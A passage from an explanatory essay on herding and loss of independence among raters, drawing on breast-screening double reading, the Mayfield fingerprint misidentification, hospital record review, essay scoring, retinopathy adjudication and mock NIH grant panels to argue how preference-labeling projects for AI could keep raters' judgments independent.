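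People who were right at first again changed their answers less often (13%) than people who were wrong (21%). A similar difference had improved the average of the numerical estimates, but it was not enough to correct the votes. A person can't move a vote partway toward another answer, and people who see that the majority agrees with them have little reason to change. Most changes therefore go toward the majority, so equal influence doesn't protect a group whose majority is wrong.

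Asking for scores first may not help either. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith describe an imaginary team deciding whether a piece of software would cost more than $100,000 to build. The true cost is lower. During the discussion, the team's average estimate falls from $132,500 to $120,000, closer to the truth, but the share of members who estimate more than $100,000 rises from 60% to 80%. Something similar could happen if raters scored two answers and discussed the scores, and the developer then kept only which answer each rater had scored higher.

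A heavily weighted minority can move the group toward its own view. In the model, this happens when the ratio of the minority's average weight to the majority's is greater than the ratio of majority to minority votes. Suppose 20 of 30 raters prefer A, and the other 10, including the lead, prefer B. B's supporters then need more than twice the average weight of A's. A lead with an influence weight of 0.3 is just enough, since B's supporters together hold about 52% of the total weight.

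### Who is in the center of a labeling pool

Matching the center of a star network to a role in a labeling project is an inference, because nobody in these experiments rated a chatbot's answers.

In a labeling project, the lead reviewer is most like the person at the center of a star network. Every rater may receive the lead's corrections, while few see each other's labels. The lead also sees everyone's work and could learn from it, as the people in the center did in the experiment, where their average error fell from 0.98 to 0.78 standard deviations. But a lead reviewer can overrule raters instead of moving toward their judgments, and in the averaging model this raises the lead's influence weight above one half.

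The chair of a calibration meeting has no special place in the network if everyone is in the same room. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, argue, however, that informal discussion acts like a star because some people talk more or persuade better. If the dominant person is no more accurate than anyone else, they predict that discussion will help when more than half of the group starts on the truth's side of the average. For a choice between two answers, that share is simply the share of raters who were right. A dominant chair would then tend to help on items that most raters get right and to do damage on items that most get wrong. (Speaking first might be a separate advantage, which a trial at the ICML 2020 conference tested.)

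The frequent forum poster is the weakest match. A poster can reach many raters without holding a title, but readers also see other people's replies, and the poster's influence depends on how many raters read and follow the posts.

All three roles differ from the experiment in ways that could matter. People at the edge of a star saw the central person's answer to the question they were working on, whereas raters often apply a lead's ruling to later items. Raters also know who made the ruling, so they may trust it more than an unexplained number on a screen, or less if they have seen the lead make mistakes.

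The central people in the experiment were also not consistently accurate or inaccurate. A participant's error on one kind of question was almost unrelated to their error on another, with average correlations of 0.03 to 0.04. A group misled on one question could therefore be helped on the next, so the errors tended to offset each other. But a lead rater who likes long answers will probably like them next week too, so their errors would accumulate.

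## Breast screening: a second reader who can see the first reader's decision

Breast screening provides the best measurements of a review tier in routine use. Two specialists examine each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breast), one after the other. At some centres the second specialist can see what the first decided, and at others the software hides it. Later biopsies and diagnoses let researchers check who was right, which is rarely possible with preference labels.

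In England, the first reader decides whether to recall a woman for more tests. The second reader answers the same question from the same images. If they agree, their decision usually stands. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides, in a step called arbitration. About four in five recalls are false alarms, so readers have to weigh missed cancers against needless tests.

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) measured what a second reader adds in one region of the Netherlands, where second readers could not see the first decision. First readers recalled 2,928 of 99,013 women and found 616 cancers. Second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, along with 530 more false alarms. A second reader who repeated the first reader's decisions would have found none of those 82 cancers,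 though some were small, slow-growing tumors that might never have caused harm.

According to *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, before mammography went digital, Dutch second readers just tried not to look at the first reader's opinion, because full blinding was too complex in practice. A single software setting can now blind the second reader.

### What English readers did with a visible decision

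Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two settings using records from a trial on reader fatigue. The records covered 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres between 2012 and 2014. For 34.2% of the women, the second reader worked blind, and the screen showed only the word "Entered" where the first reader's opinion would have been. (A determined reader could still have looked through the paper notes, but few would have had time.)

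| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Readers disagreed, all women | 3.57% | 3.37% |
| Readers disagreed after the first reader recalled | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Women with a cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

The second row contains the main result. When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers who could see that decision were more likely to recall her than blinded second readers were, but blinding made almost no difference when the first reader had not recalled her. For women at their first screening whom the first reader had not recalled, Cooper and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the second reader's chance of recalling them as 2.33% when blinded and 2.32% when not.

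Radiologists call this alliterative error, a term from Smith's 1967 monograph on mistakes in their field. A second reader sees an earlier interpretation, leans toward it and repeats its mistake. Smith thought the repeated mistake could as easily be a missed abnormality as a harmless one taken too seriously. The English data show only the second kind. This is probably because "no recall" is the verdict on about 95% of women, so the second reader learns very little from seeing it, while a recall suggests that there is something to find.

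If copying accounts for the whole difference, second readers copied about 15% of the recalls they could see, since 33.0% is about 85% of 38.6%. First readers recalled 39,407 women in view of the second reader, so on that assumption blind second reading would have sent roughly 2,200 more of these cases to an arbiter, a difference that barely shows in the overall disagreement rates.

Unblinded reading did not find more cancers, as it should have if seeing a recall had often drawn the second reader's attention to a real tumor they would have overlooked. Cooper and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, and found no meaningful difference in the share of all cancers that screening caught (82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without). Blinding does seem to have reduced false alarms. After adjustment for age, screening history and differences between centres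 and readers, the odds of recall were about 13% lower with a blinded second reader (odds ratio 0.869, 95% credible interval 0.826 to 0.913). That figure is for a woman of average age who had attended before. The weaker figure in the abstract, 0.923, is for 60-year-olds at their first screening.

However, centres were not randomly assigned to a setting, so differences between the settings may reflect more than blinding. Even first readers, who never have an earlier decision to copy, recalled 5.09% of women when the second reader was blinded and 5.35% when not. Centres that chose blinding may have had more experienced staff or different patients. First readers may also have recalled more women out of caution when they knew a colleague would see their decision, much as Lorenz and colleagues suspected that students made safer guesses when others would see them.

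Six centres used both settings, and among their 179,573 women the odds of recall were again about 12% lower with blinding. Differences between centres are therefore a less convincing explanation, though readers within a centre may have differed too. The evidence is fairly strong that second readers followed visible recalls, but weaker that blinding caused the better predictive value.

### How agreement keeps a case from the arbiter

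An arbiter sees only the cases on which the two readers disagree. When the second reader copies the first reader's mistaken recall, the arbiter never gets a chance to catch the mistake. The same thing can happen in a labeling project that sends only disputed items to a lead.

Suppose two raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time, and an arbiter is right on 80% of the items they split on. If the raters work independently, both are right on 49% of items, both are wrong on 9%, and they split on the other 42%. The arbiter correctly settles 80% of those splits, or 33.6% of all items, so the final label is right 82.6% of the time.

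If the second rater sees the first label and copies it half the time (a copying rate, c, of 0.5), the two raters disagree on only 21% of items. Both are right on 59.5% and both are wrong on 19.5%, more than twice as many as before. The arbiter's correct decisions add 16.8 percentage points to the 59.5%, so the final label is right 76.3% of the time.

| Copying rate | Raters split | Both wrong | Final label right |
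|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 9% | 82.6% |
| 0.15 | 35.7% | 12.2% | 80.7% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 19.5% | 76.3% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 70% |

Each rater is still right 70% of the time in every row. The loss comes entirely from the mistakes that no longer reach the arbiter, and the final accuracy follows a simple rule:

final accuracy = c × 70% + (1 − c) × 82.6%

Copied items are only as accurate as the first rater, while the rest get the full benefit of a second opinion and an arbiter. At a copying rate of c = 1, the developer pays for two raters but the labels are only as accurate as the first rater's. At c = 0.5, the raters' agreement rises from 58% to 79% and the arbiter has half as much work.

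The size of the loss depends on how accurate the arbiter is. Raters probably split most often on hard items, where an arbiter may do worse than usual. If the arbiter is right on only 60% of the disputed items, the final label is right 74.2% of the time without copying and 72.1% at c = 0.5.

The calculation also assumes that raters copy both kinds of label equally. English readers copied in one direction, so their extra mistakes tended to be unnecessary recalls and were partly systematic. A labeling project could have a similar problem if reviewers readily accept a colleague's flag that an answer is unsafe but judge the answer themselves when there is no flag.

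Some English centres sent cases to arbitration even when both readers wanted a recall, to reduce the number of recalls. The arbiter therefore also reviewed cases where the second reader may have copied the first reader's decision to recall, which would otherwise have skipped arbitration. A labeling project could likewise send a random sample of agreed items to an arbiter, whose rulings would also give an estimate of how many mistakes the raters shared.

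### The Dutch screens, where one recall was enough

The Netherlands had no arbitration, and a woman went to hospital for tests if either reader recalled her. Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues followed 87,487 screens from 2009 to 2011 in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*. The programme switched between blinded and unblinded reading every month, as Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues explain in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred at non-blinded or blinded double reading*, a companion study of the same screens. This monthly alternation rules out the explanation that one set of centres had better readers than another, though it isn't random assignment.

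Screening caught 83% of cancers in the blinded months and 76% in the unblinded ones. Blinded readers also recalled more women (3.3%, compared with just under 3%) and raised more false alarms. Weber and colleagues found that needle biopsies were also more frequent in the blinded months.

The Dutch result looks like the reverse of the English one, where blinding led to fewer recalls and made no difference to the share of cancers caught. The rule for handling disagreement explains much of the contrast. If one reader's recall is enough to send a woman to hospital, the second reader can change the outcome only by recalling someone the first reader passed. The higher Dutch recall rate with blinding therefore suggests that unblinded second readers were going along with first readers' decisions not to recall.

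English second readers did not do that to any measurable extent, and neither study shows why the two groups differed. Perhaps the English readers found it easier to disagree because a disagreement only sent the case to an arbiter. A Dutch reader who was the only one to recall a woman sent her to hospital against a colleague's visible judgment.

The same Dutch group later had a third reader settle the disagreements retrospectively, to estimate what arbitration would have done. Cooper and colleagues report that blinded reading then led to slightly fewer recalls than unblinded reading (2.2% against 2.3%), and a larger share of the recalled women had cancer (31.2% against 27.5%). Blinded reading also caught 76% of cancers, compared with 72.7% for unblinded reading. The researchers did not test these differences statistically, and a third reader looking back at old cases may decide differently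 from one whose decision affects a patient. But the differences in the recall rate and in the share of recalled women with cancer were in the same direction as in the English figures.

Even the blinded Dutch readers could see an earlier opinion, according to Coolen and colleagues. The mammographer, who takes the images, notes whether she would recall the woman, and this note was visible to both radiologists. If her note misled both radiologists, they would have made the same mistake without either seeing the other's decision.

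### Less experienced readers follow more

De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined which readers follow which colleagues' decisions, using 83,265 cases read by 11 people in the North East of Scotland between 2015 and 2020. The second reader began blind but could choose to reveal the first reader's decision and name. A third reader settled disagreements.

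They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.58 across the 81 pairings and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Agreement tended to be higher when the first reader was the more experienced of the two (kappa had a correlation of −0.40 with the second reader's advantage in years of experience).

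For four of the ten readers whom de Vries and colleagues could test, agreement with the same partners changed significantly depending on whether that reader went first or second. Skill alone would not produce this change, because if two people judge independently, their kappa should be the same whichever of them reads first.

De Vries and colleagues found no significant difference in recall or cancer detection rates for pairings that agreed more. This is only mild reassurance that the service's results weren't harmed, because only a very large effect would have been detectable. The readers found 712 cancers in total, or about nine per pairing, and detection rates ranged from 0 to 31 per 1,000 women. The study also had no data on interval cancers, which are the cases most likely to reveal what both readers missed. The service didn't record when a second reader had chosen to look at the first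 decision, so nobody could compare the cases in which they looked with those in which they didn't.

In labeling projects the reviewer is usually senior to the rater. The Scottish evidence suggests that such reviewers will copy less than novices would, but seniority doesn't seem to prevent copying altogether. Cooper and colleagues' second readers performed better than the first readers in both settings, which suggests that senior staff often read second. Even so, the second readers followed some of the recalls they could see.

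### A fingerprint that several experts confirmed

In one well-documented criminal investigation, a series of checks failed together. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI, whose computer search returned 20 candidate matches. *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, part of a 2006 report by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes what followed.

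Terry Green, an FBI examiner, matched the print to the fourth candidate, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, verified the match. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, looked at their results and agreed. Two more examiners looked informally and noticed features that didn't fit, but both said they lacked time to finish, and neither stopped the identification.

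In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, and the FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to argue for the match. Agents arrested Mayfield on May 6. On May 19 a court-appointed expert, Kenneth Moses, also confirmed the match. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification five days later.

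In its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the Inspector General's office did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. A panel of outside experts called the later checks "tainted" by knowledge of Green's conclusion, and Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his review. But Massey had declined an interview and left no notes of his reasoning, and colleagues said that another examiner's opinion would not have swayed him. The two men's prints were also unusually alike, with up to ten features in similar positions, so skilled examiners could have made the same mistake independently.

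The office gave weight to the fact that Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to please, reached the same conclusion. But he knew that the FBI had made the identification the court asked him to review, and he later recalled the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His agreement therefore can't show how many examiners would have matched the print to Mayfield without knowing that anyone else had.

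At the time, the FBI laboratory verified only positive matches, as the DOJ Office of the Inspector General explains in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), so verifiers knew what the first examiner had decided even before they saw any notes. Examiners could also choose their own verifier. Wieners said he had not had to resolve any dispute between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

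The FBI later introduced blind verification for the conclusions with the highest risk of error, such as those in cases that rest on a single matched print. A supervisor picks a verifier from another team, who receives an unmarked photograph. Some blind packages contain prints that the first examiner did not match, so verifiers can no longer infer a match from receiving one. The laboratory had considered adding decoy prints, but found them difficult and slow to prepare. Examiners told the Inspector General's office that they couldn't guess the first conclusion from a blind package. Every examiner interviewed for the office's 2011 review had been involved in at least a few disagreements with a verifier. Examiners in 2006 had described such disagreements as extremely unusual.

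A labeling project can reveal the first answer in the same way. If reviewers receive only the items a rater flagged as unsafe, hiding the flag doesn't conceal the rater's judgment.

### Where a visible decision helps

De Vries and colleagues suggest that unblinded reading could be used in training, with newly qualified readers starting as second readers who can see an experienced colleague's decision. They accept that the loss of independence may lower cancer detection.

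As with majority votes, copying can make the final decision more accurate when the first reader is much better than the second. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time goes first, a novice who is right 60% of the time goes second, and the arbiter is right on 80% of the items they disagree on. If the novice judges independently, the final label is right 87.6% of the time. If the novice always copies the expert, it is right 90% of the time, because the novice's mistakes no longer send the expert's correct labels to a less reliable arbiter. If the arbiter is instead right on 90% of the disputed items, independent judgment is more accurate than copying, at 91.8%.

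This argument applies when the expert goes first. In a labeling project where a senior reviewer checks a junior rater's work, the expert goes second and sees a label from someone who knows less. The reviewer's independent judgment is most valuable in this order, and the developer loses it if the reviewer copies the junior rater's label.

Visible decisions also save time, which is probably why many projects use them. In the Scottish data, a pairing with a kappa of 0.8 would send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbiter than one with a kappa of 0.4. But reading time is a small part of the cost of screening. Coolen and colleagues put the total cost of a Dutch screening examination at €66 in 2014, with less than a tenth going to the radiologists. People's time is probably a much larger share of the cost of a preference label, so a labeling company has more reason to want quick approvals.

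If the Scottish software recorded each blind decision before revealing the first reader's, it would work like the record-then-revise review that the Estimize pilot suggested. A novice could still learn from what the expert chose. A labeling project that did this could send an item to the arbiter whenever the two original decisions differed, even if the second rater had since changed their mind. In the example with two raters who are each right 70% of the time, the final label would still be right 82.6% of the time, however often the second rater switched. But the arbiter would have to rule on all 42% of the items, so switching would no longer reduce the arbiter's workload.

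## Hospital record review: pairs who discuss their disagreements

Two raters who talk can explain their decisions and point to evidence, which they can't do when one only sees the other's decision on a screen. Hospitals rely on such discussion when they investigate harm to patients. A physician reads the record of a hospital stay and rates the care, and because physicians often disagree, review programs may have two of them discuss the case. In 2000 Hofer and colleagues published a test of whether discussion makes these ratings more reliable. After discussion, partners agreed much more with each other, but hardly any more with physicians who had discussed the same record in another pair.

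### Thirteen physicians and 95 records

The 13 physicians, all board-certified, completed 741 reviews of 95 records. Each patient had suffered a severe adverse event linked to an abnormal laboratory result, such as too little potassium in the blood, kidney failure or a toxic level of the heart drug digoxin. Each physician first worked alone, rating how far medical care had caused the event and how good the care leading up to it had been. The review form set the questions but left the physicians to judge what counted as good care. They then met in pairs, discussed their disagreements, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the record again.

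Hofer and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between records. It is 1 when reviewers always give a record the same rating and 0 when one reviewer's rating doesn't help predict another's. For ratings reduced to two categories, they used kappa. They calculated reliability once for the two members of a pair and once for reviewers from different pairs.

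| Rating | Within pairs | Across pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the event, before discussion | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Whether care caused the event, after discussion | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Quality of care, before discussion | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Quality of care, after discussion | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

A simple model explains the last column. Treat each rating as the sum of something about the record that all reviewers pick up, something that only the two partners share, and something peculiar to one reviewer. If these vary independently, with variances R, P and E, then

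within-pair reliability = (R + P) / (R + P + E)

across-pair reliability = R / (R + P + E)

The difference between the two is P's share of the variation. For quality of care, that share rose from 21% to 41% after discussion, while the share that all reviewers detected rose from 14% to 17%.

Suppose one physician overlooked a potassium result on page 40. Every pair has that page, so discussion should lead other pairs to the same result and move their ratings in the same direction, which increases R. Suppose instead that the partners disagree about whether a doctor gave poor care by waiting a day to act, and one accepts the other's view. Another pair may reach the opposite conclusion, so only P increases. In this study, most of the increase from discussion was in P, and Hofer and colleagues call the improvement within pairs illusory.

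Agreement across pairs is an imperfect measure of accuracy. If one pair in ten noticed a decisive result that everyone else missed, that pair would have moved toward the truth and away from the other nine. A large rise in agreement wouldn't prove anyone right either, since physicians with the same training could all talk themselves into the same mistake. But if the discussions had often turned up overlooked evidence, agreement across pairs should have risen by more than 0.03 or 0.04.

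A hospital that wants one score per record might average the partners' ratings. Under the model, the averages from two pairs who had each discussed the quality of care would correlate at about 0.22. Averaging the ratings of two physicians from different pairs who never conferred would give about 0.25, so discussion brings no improvement on this measure. Someone who had only the within-pair figure of 0.58 and applied the standard formula for the average of two ratings, 2r/(1 + r), would report a reliability of 0.73.

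*A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* notes a similar pattern in grant review panels, where agreement rises within a panel but not between panels.

### Partners who agreed before they spoke

Even the first ratings, which the physicians gave before discussing a record, were more alike within pairs than across them. For quality of care, reliability was 0.35 between partners and 0.14 between physicians from different pairs. Hofer and colleagues suggest that people who review in pairs learn to be consistent with each other and carry this consistency into cases they haven't yet discussed.

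If so, hiding a partner's rating doesn't make two ratings independent once the partners have discussed enough earlier cases. This weakens the record-then-revise procedure, which treats a rater's first, blind answer as a separate opinion, because that answer may be much less separate by the tenth week than in the first. Partners might also have been alike from the start, perhaps because they trained at the same hospital. A labeling project could check whether discussion is the cause by tracking whether partners' blind labels grow more alike over time and whether the similarity fades when raters change partners.

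Some of what partners share may be how harshly they rate. In *Profiling quality of care* (2004), Hofer, Asch and colleagues had 12 reviewers judge a year of treatment from 70 patients' records. Between 9% and 30% of the variation in ratings came from some reviewers being harsher than others, depending on what they were rating.

People who have worked together for years can also share a mistake that discussion won't remove. Minson and colleagues (2011) asked long-term dance partners to estimate their own performance scores. Both members of a couple tended to guess too high, and working together did not make their estimates more accurate.

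### Mistakes that discussion can correct

Discussion does help in other settings. In three further studies by Minson and colleagues, pairs who estimated quantities together were more accurate than individuals. Pairs did better when they had to discuss the number than when they only traded bids, and better still when they asked about each other's reasons instead of explaining their own. When the lead does most of the explaining in a calibration meeting, the group is using the less effective of these two approaches.

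Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2017), in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, found that discussion was good at removing extremely large errors if people first made independent estimates, but harmed accuracy if they didn't, because pairs then considered too narrow a range of answers. On scales with natural limits, discussion after independent estimates was only about as accurate as averaging them. Preference scales have such limits, so if a developer already averages independent ratings, a meeting probably won't make them much more accurate.

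The benefit of discussion is harder to judge when nobody knows the right answer. *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories* reports an experiment in which people classified material for a literature review. Agreement rose from 45% to 88% after they talked. The researchers say that discussion corrected misreadings and that true disagreements remained. They may well be right, but agreement would rise just as much if raters simply gave in to each other. Hofer's results with physicians are a reason to compare ratings across groups as well.

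In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers independently rated the strength of published studies and then agreed on a score. Their consensus matched the harshest of the three ratings in 21 of 27 cases and was one step above it in the other six. The researchers see this as strong evidence that discussion brings missed flaws to light, which is reasonable because a flaw that one reviewer has noticed should lower everybody's rating. But a group that always deferred to its strictest member would produce the same pattern.

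*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) describes a similar shift in a project that used texts from administrative records to estimate how much money went to research. Three readers discussed 152 texts they had disagreed on. After the discussion, they counted 67% of the money in those texts as research, whereas their majority votes would have counted 47%. Without a second group of readers, it is hard to tell whether they found better evidence or followed a persuasive colleague.

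Hospital reviewers have kept discussing cases. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, reviewers discussed every death they considered partly avoidable with a more expert colleague. One purpose was to reduce false positives, which a colleague can do by finding an innocent explanation in the notes. But this step would not have covered deaths that a reviewer had wrongly judged unavoidable.

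### When essay raters negotiate a score

Rating essays is closer to preference labeling, since raters judge the quality of writing. In 2005 Johnson, Penny and colleagues tested whether raters who disagreed came closer to an expert committee's scores by discussing the essay or by averaging their scores. Lindhardsen (2020) summarizes the results in *Co-equal Participation and Accuracy Perceptions in Communal Writing Assessment*. For a single overall score, the two methods were almost equally close to the experts. When raters scored features separately, discussion was slightly but not significantly closer on content and organization, and about as close as averaging on style, conventions and sentence formation.

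Johnson and colleagues also checked whether one rater tended to get their way. The discussed scores matched one partner's original score more often than the other's, a possible sign of dominance or deference, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. When one rater prevailed, the discussed scores still had a correlation of 0.86 with the experts' scores, which is some reassurance that dominance did little damage. But a correlation wouldn't reveal that a dominant rater marks every essay one point too high, and the experts may share the dominant rater's taste.

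Lindhardsen then recorded 10 pairs of experienced Danish raters as they agreed on scores for 15 English essays per pair, on a 10-point scale. Before their discussions, partners had given the same score to 70 of the 150 essays. Of the other 80, they settled on the midpoint for 15, and one partner moved further than the other on 65. Many of these uneven concessions were unavoidable because the two scores were often adjacent and the scale had no half points.

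In the most lopsided pair, Astrid's score prevailed nine times and Helle's once. If coin tosses decided who conceded, a split like that would turn up in at least one of ten such pairs about one time in five. In six of the ten pairs, the rater who spoke less prevailed more often. Hans, for example, produced about two-thirds of the words in his pair, but his score prevailed twice and his partner's four times.

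A developer therefore can't find the dominant rater by timing how long each person speaks in a meeting. Comparing final scores with original ones works better, but it can also miss that rater. Ahmadi (2020) studied three sessions in which five Iranian raters negotiated scores for a speaking test, and found that dominance did not always appear as more talk or changed scores. It depended partly on how the discussion shaped the raters' understanding of the criteria. A rater whose interpretation of the criteria is accepted by the others may influence later items without persuading anyone again.

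Lindhardsen's raters were very happy with the results, and considered the joint score more accurate than their own in 95% of the cases where the two differed. She warns that people who do this work for a living have a reason to believe in it. Hofer's physicians could also see that they agreed much more, but nearly all of that improvement disappeared when they were compared with other pairs.

Clauser, Clyman and Swanson (1999), in *Components of Rater Error in a Complex Performance Assessment*, made a related comparison with 15 raters and about 400 medical students. They treated the group in which a rater worked as a separate source of error, much like P in the model, and found that discussion did little to make scores more precise. Trace, Janssen and Meier (2017), in *Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment*, found more benefit in negotiation, which could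 reduce rater bias and improve raters' understanding of the scale. They also note that two raters who reach consensus don't need a third.

### Medical images: finding a lesion and agreeing on a definition

Developers of medical AI often test models against adjudicated labels. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied such labels for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs, then discussed every one they differed on until all three agreed.

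The individual specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases that this consensus graded as moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of their independent grades caught 88.1%, so the group identified the other 11.9% only through discussion. But the same three people produced both the grades and the consensus, so these figures alone can't show that the consensus was right.

Other evidence in the study suggests that much of it was. A separate group of three ophthalmologists graded the same images, and a retina specialist reviewed the 193 cases where their majority grade differed from the consensus. The most common cause, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens that looked like disease. Graders can check for either by looking at the photograph again.

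The model's results support the same conclusion. Krause and colleagues trained it on images that the panel had not adjudicated, then tested it at increasing image resolution. Its score for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the panel's consensus, but by less than 0.01 against the specialists' majority vote. (The score is the probability that the model ranks a diseased image above a healthy one.) If discussion had merely made the panelists agree, sharper images should not have brought a model trained on other people's labels closer to their consensus. This is the closest the study comes to a comparison across groups, although the researchers used a separate set of adjudicated images to choose the model's settings.

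The panel also agreed on definitions that could not be derived from the photographs. The official definitions were unclear in places, such as whether an image with numerous hemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. The specialists settled on more precise definitions of their own, which resolved many of their disagreements. Another panel could have chosen different definitions and been just as consistent. In one case, the protocol already specified counting deposits within one disc diameter of the center of the retina. Some specialists had been counting them within two, so they regraded the images.

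Later work still tends to report agreement among raters who discussed their disagreements with each other. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, two trainee specialists reached a kappa of about 0.9 on retinal severity after eight consensus meetings with a senior colleague. Graders trained by a different senior colleague might not have agreed with them nearly as well.

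Labels from another source can provide an outside check, though a mismatch can have more than one explanation. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels drawn from radiologists' written reports with labels that readers reconciled after looking at the chest X-rays. The two sets of labels agreed with each other less than two people labeling the reports did. Of 165 images with a reconciled label of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), 123 had no positive label from the report. The radiologists may have missed the finding, or seen it and thought it too minor to mention.

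In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) applied adjudication to chatbot answers to medical questions. First-pass annotators looked for factual errors, and medical experts or fact-checkers then ruled on 834 disputed or suspicious passages, many of which OpenAI's GPT-5 had flagged. An individual first-pass annotator had caught only about a fifth of the errors that adjudicators later confirmed, which suggests that a second look can add a great deal when the errors are factual.

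The adjudicators were much less consistent with each other. When two medical experts ruled on the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05. The experts marked an error in about five out of six passages in this pool, so two experts who usually answered "error" would often agree by chance. The adjudicators also read the earlier comments before giving their final verdict, and Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could sway them.

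Cecil and Freedman measured agreement between experts and fact-checkers with cross-replication reliability, which extends Cohen's kappa to raters from different groups, and got 0.18. A labeling company could use the same statistic to compare two calibration groups that had separately discussed the same items.

### A missed fact and a difference in taste

Hastie (2016) separates discussion about what to believe from discussion about what to value or prefer. Medical reviewers agree more on the more factual questions. In *Peer review of the quality of care*, reviewers reached reliabilities above 0.40 on five measures of patient outcomes, but on none of the measures of how well clinicians had managed the patients. According to a summary in *Health Care Quality*, nurses and physicians who read the same records had fair to moderate agreement about complications but little better than chance agreement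 about quality. The physicians in Hofer's study likewise agreed more about what had caused an event than about how good the care had been.

Even a question of fact can involve a personal threshold. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked the labels of two public X-ray collections. In 40 of their 47 disagreements, one saw the labeled disease and the other either reported no finding or couldn't make it out. Pointing to the spot might settle many of these cases. In others, both radiologists may see the same faint shadow but disagree about whether it is dark enough to count.

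In preference labeling, suppose a user pastes in a train timetable and asks how to reach Leeds by noon on Sunday. Answer B is clearly laid out but recommends the 9:40, which, according to a footnote, runs only on weekdays. One rater picks B, her partner shows her the footnote, and she switches to A. Discussion settled their disagreement, and any other pair that looks at the footnote should reach the same label.

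Suppose a user wants a short note for a colleague whose father has died. Answer A is two plain sentences, and answer B is warmer and offers help. Both are kind and neither contains a mistake. One rater prefers A and the other prefers B, but after they talk, the first gives way and both record B. Another pair with the same split records A. If raters are evenly divided on such notes and every pair talks until it agrees, agreement within pairs rises from 50% to 100%, while agreement across pairs stays at 50%. The raters are as divided as before, but comparing the two labels within each pair no longer shows it.

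A developer with good reason to want warm condolence notes can say so in the guidelines, where every pair and anyone who objects can read it. If it wants to know what users prefer, it should keep the two original labels, because a reward model trained on one vote for each note would learn that the notes are about equally good.

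## Mock grant panels: how talk about the scale creates a local standard

Hofer's figures show that physicians came to agree with their partners, but not what the partners said to each other. For *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues filmed the discussions in four mock grant panels, which scored applications from the same pool. The panelists were experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of its research through panels of scientists who score grant applications. After talking, the members of each panel agreed much more with each other, but not with the other panels. The recordings show reviewers working out together what a score of 4 was supposed to mean.

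### Four panels and 25 cancer grants

The 42 reviewers worked in panels of 10, 12, 12 and 8, and the smallest panel met by video. The pool held 25 real applications for cancer research with the names changed. The NIH had funded 16 of them at the first attempt and the other nine after the applicants revised them. (The mock panels saw the unrevised versions of those nine.)

The meetings followed the NIH's procedure. Three reviewers read an application closely and score it alone, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel drops the half of its applications with the worst average scores and discusses each of the others for about 15 minutes. The three reviewers announce their scores and summarize their views, the other members join the discussion, and the three then announce their final scores. The other members score privately, but anyone who scores outside the range of those three final scores is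 expected to tell the panel. The panel's score is the average of everyone's final scores, multiplied by 10.

### Agreement inside and between the panels

Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which Cecil and Freedman also used for their medical experts:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two scores. The observed figure averages this over pairs of scores for the same application. The chance figure averages it over all pairs of scores, whichever applications they belong to. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement chance would produce, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Krippendorff considers 0.80 reliable and allows tentative conclusions from 0.67.

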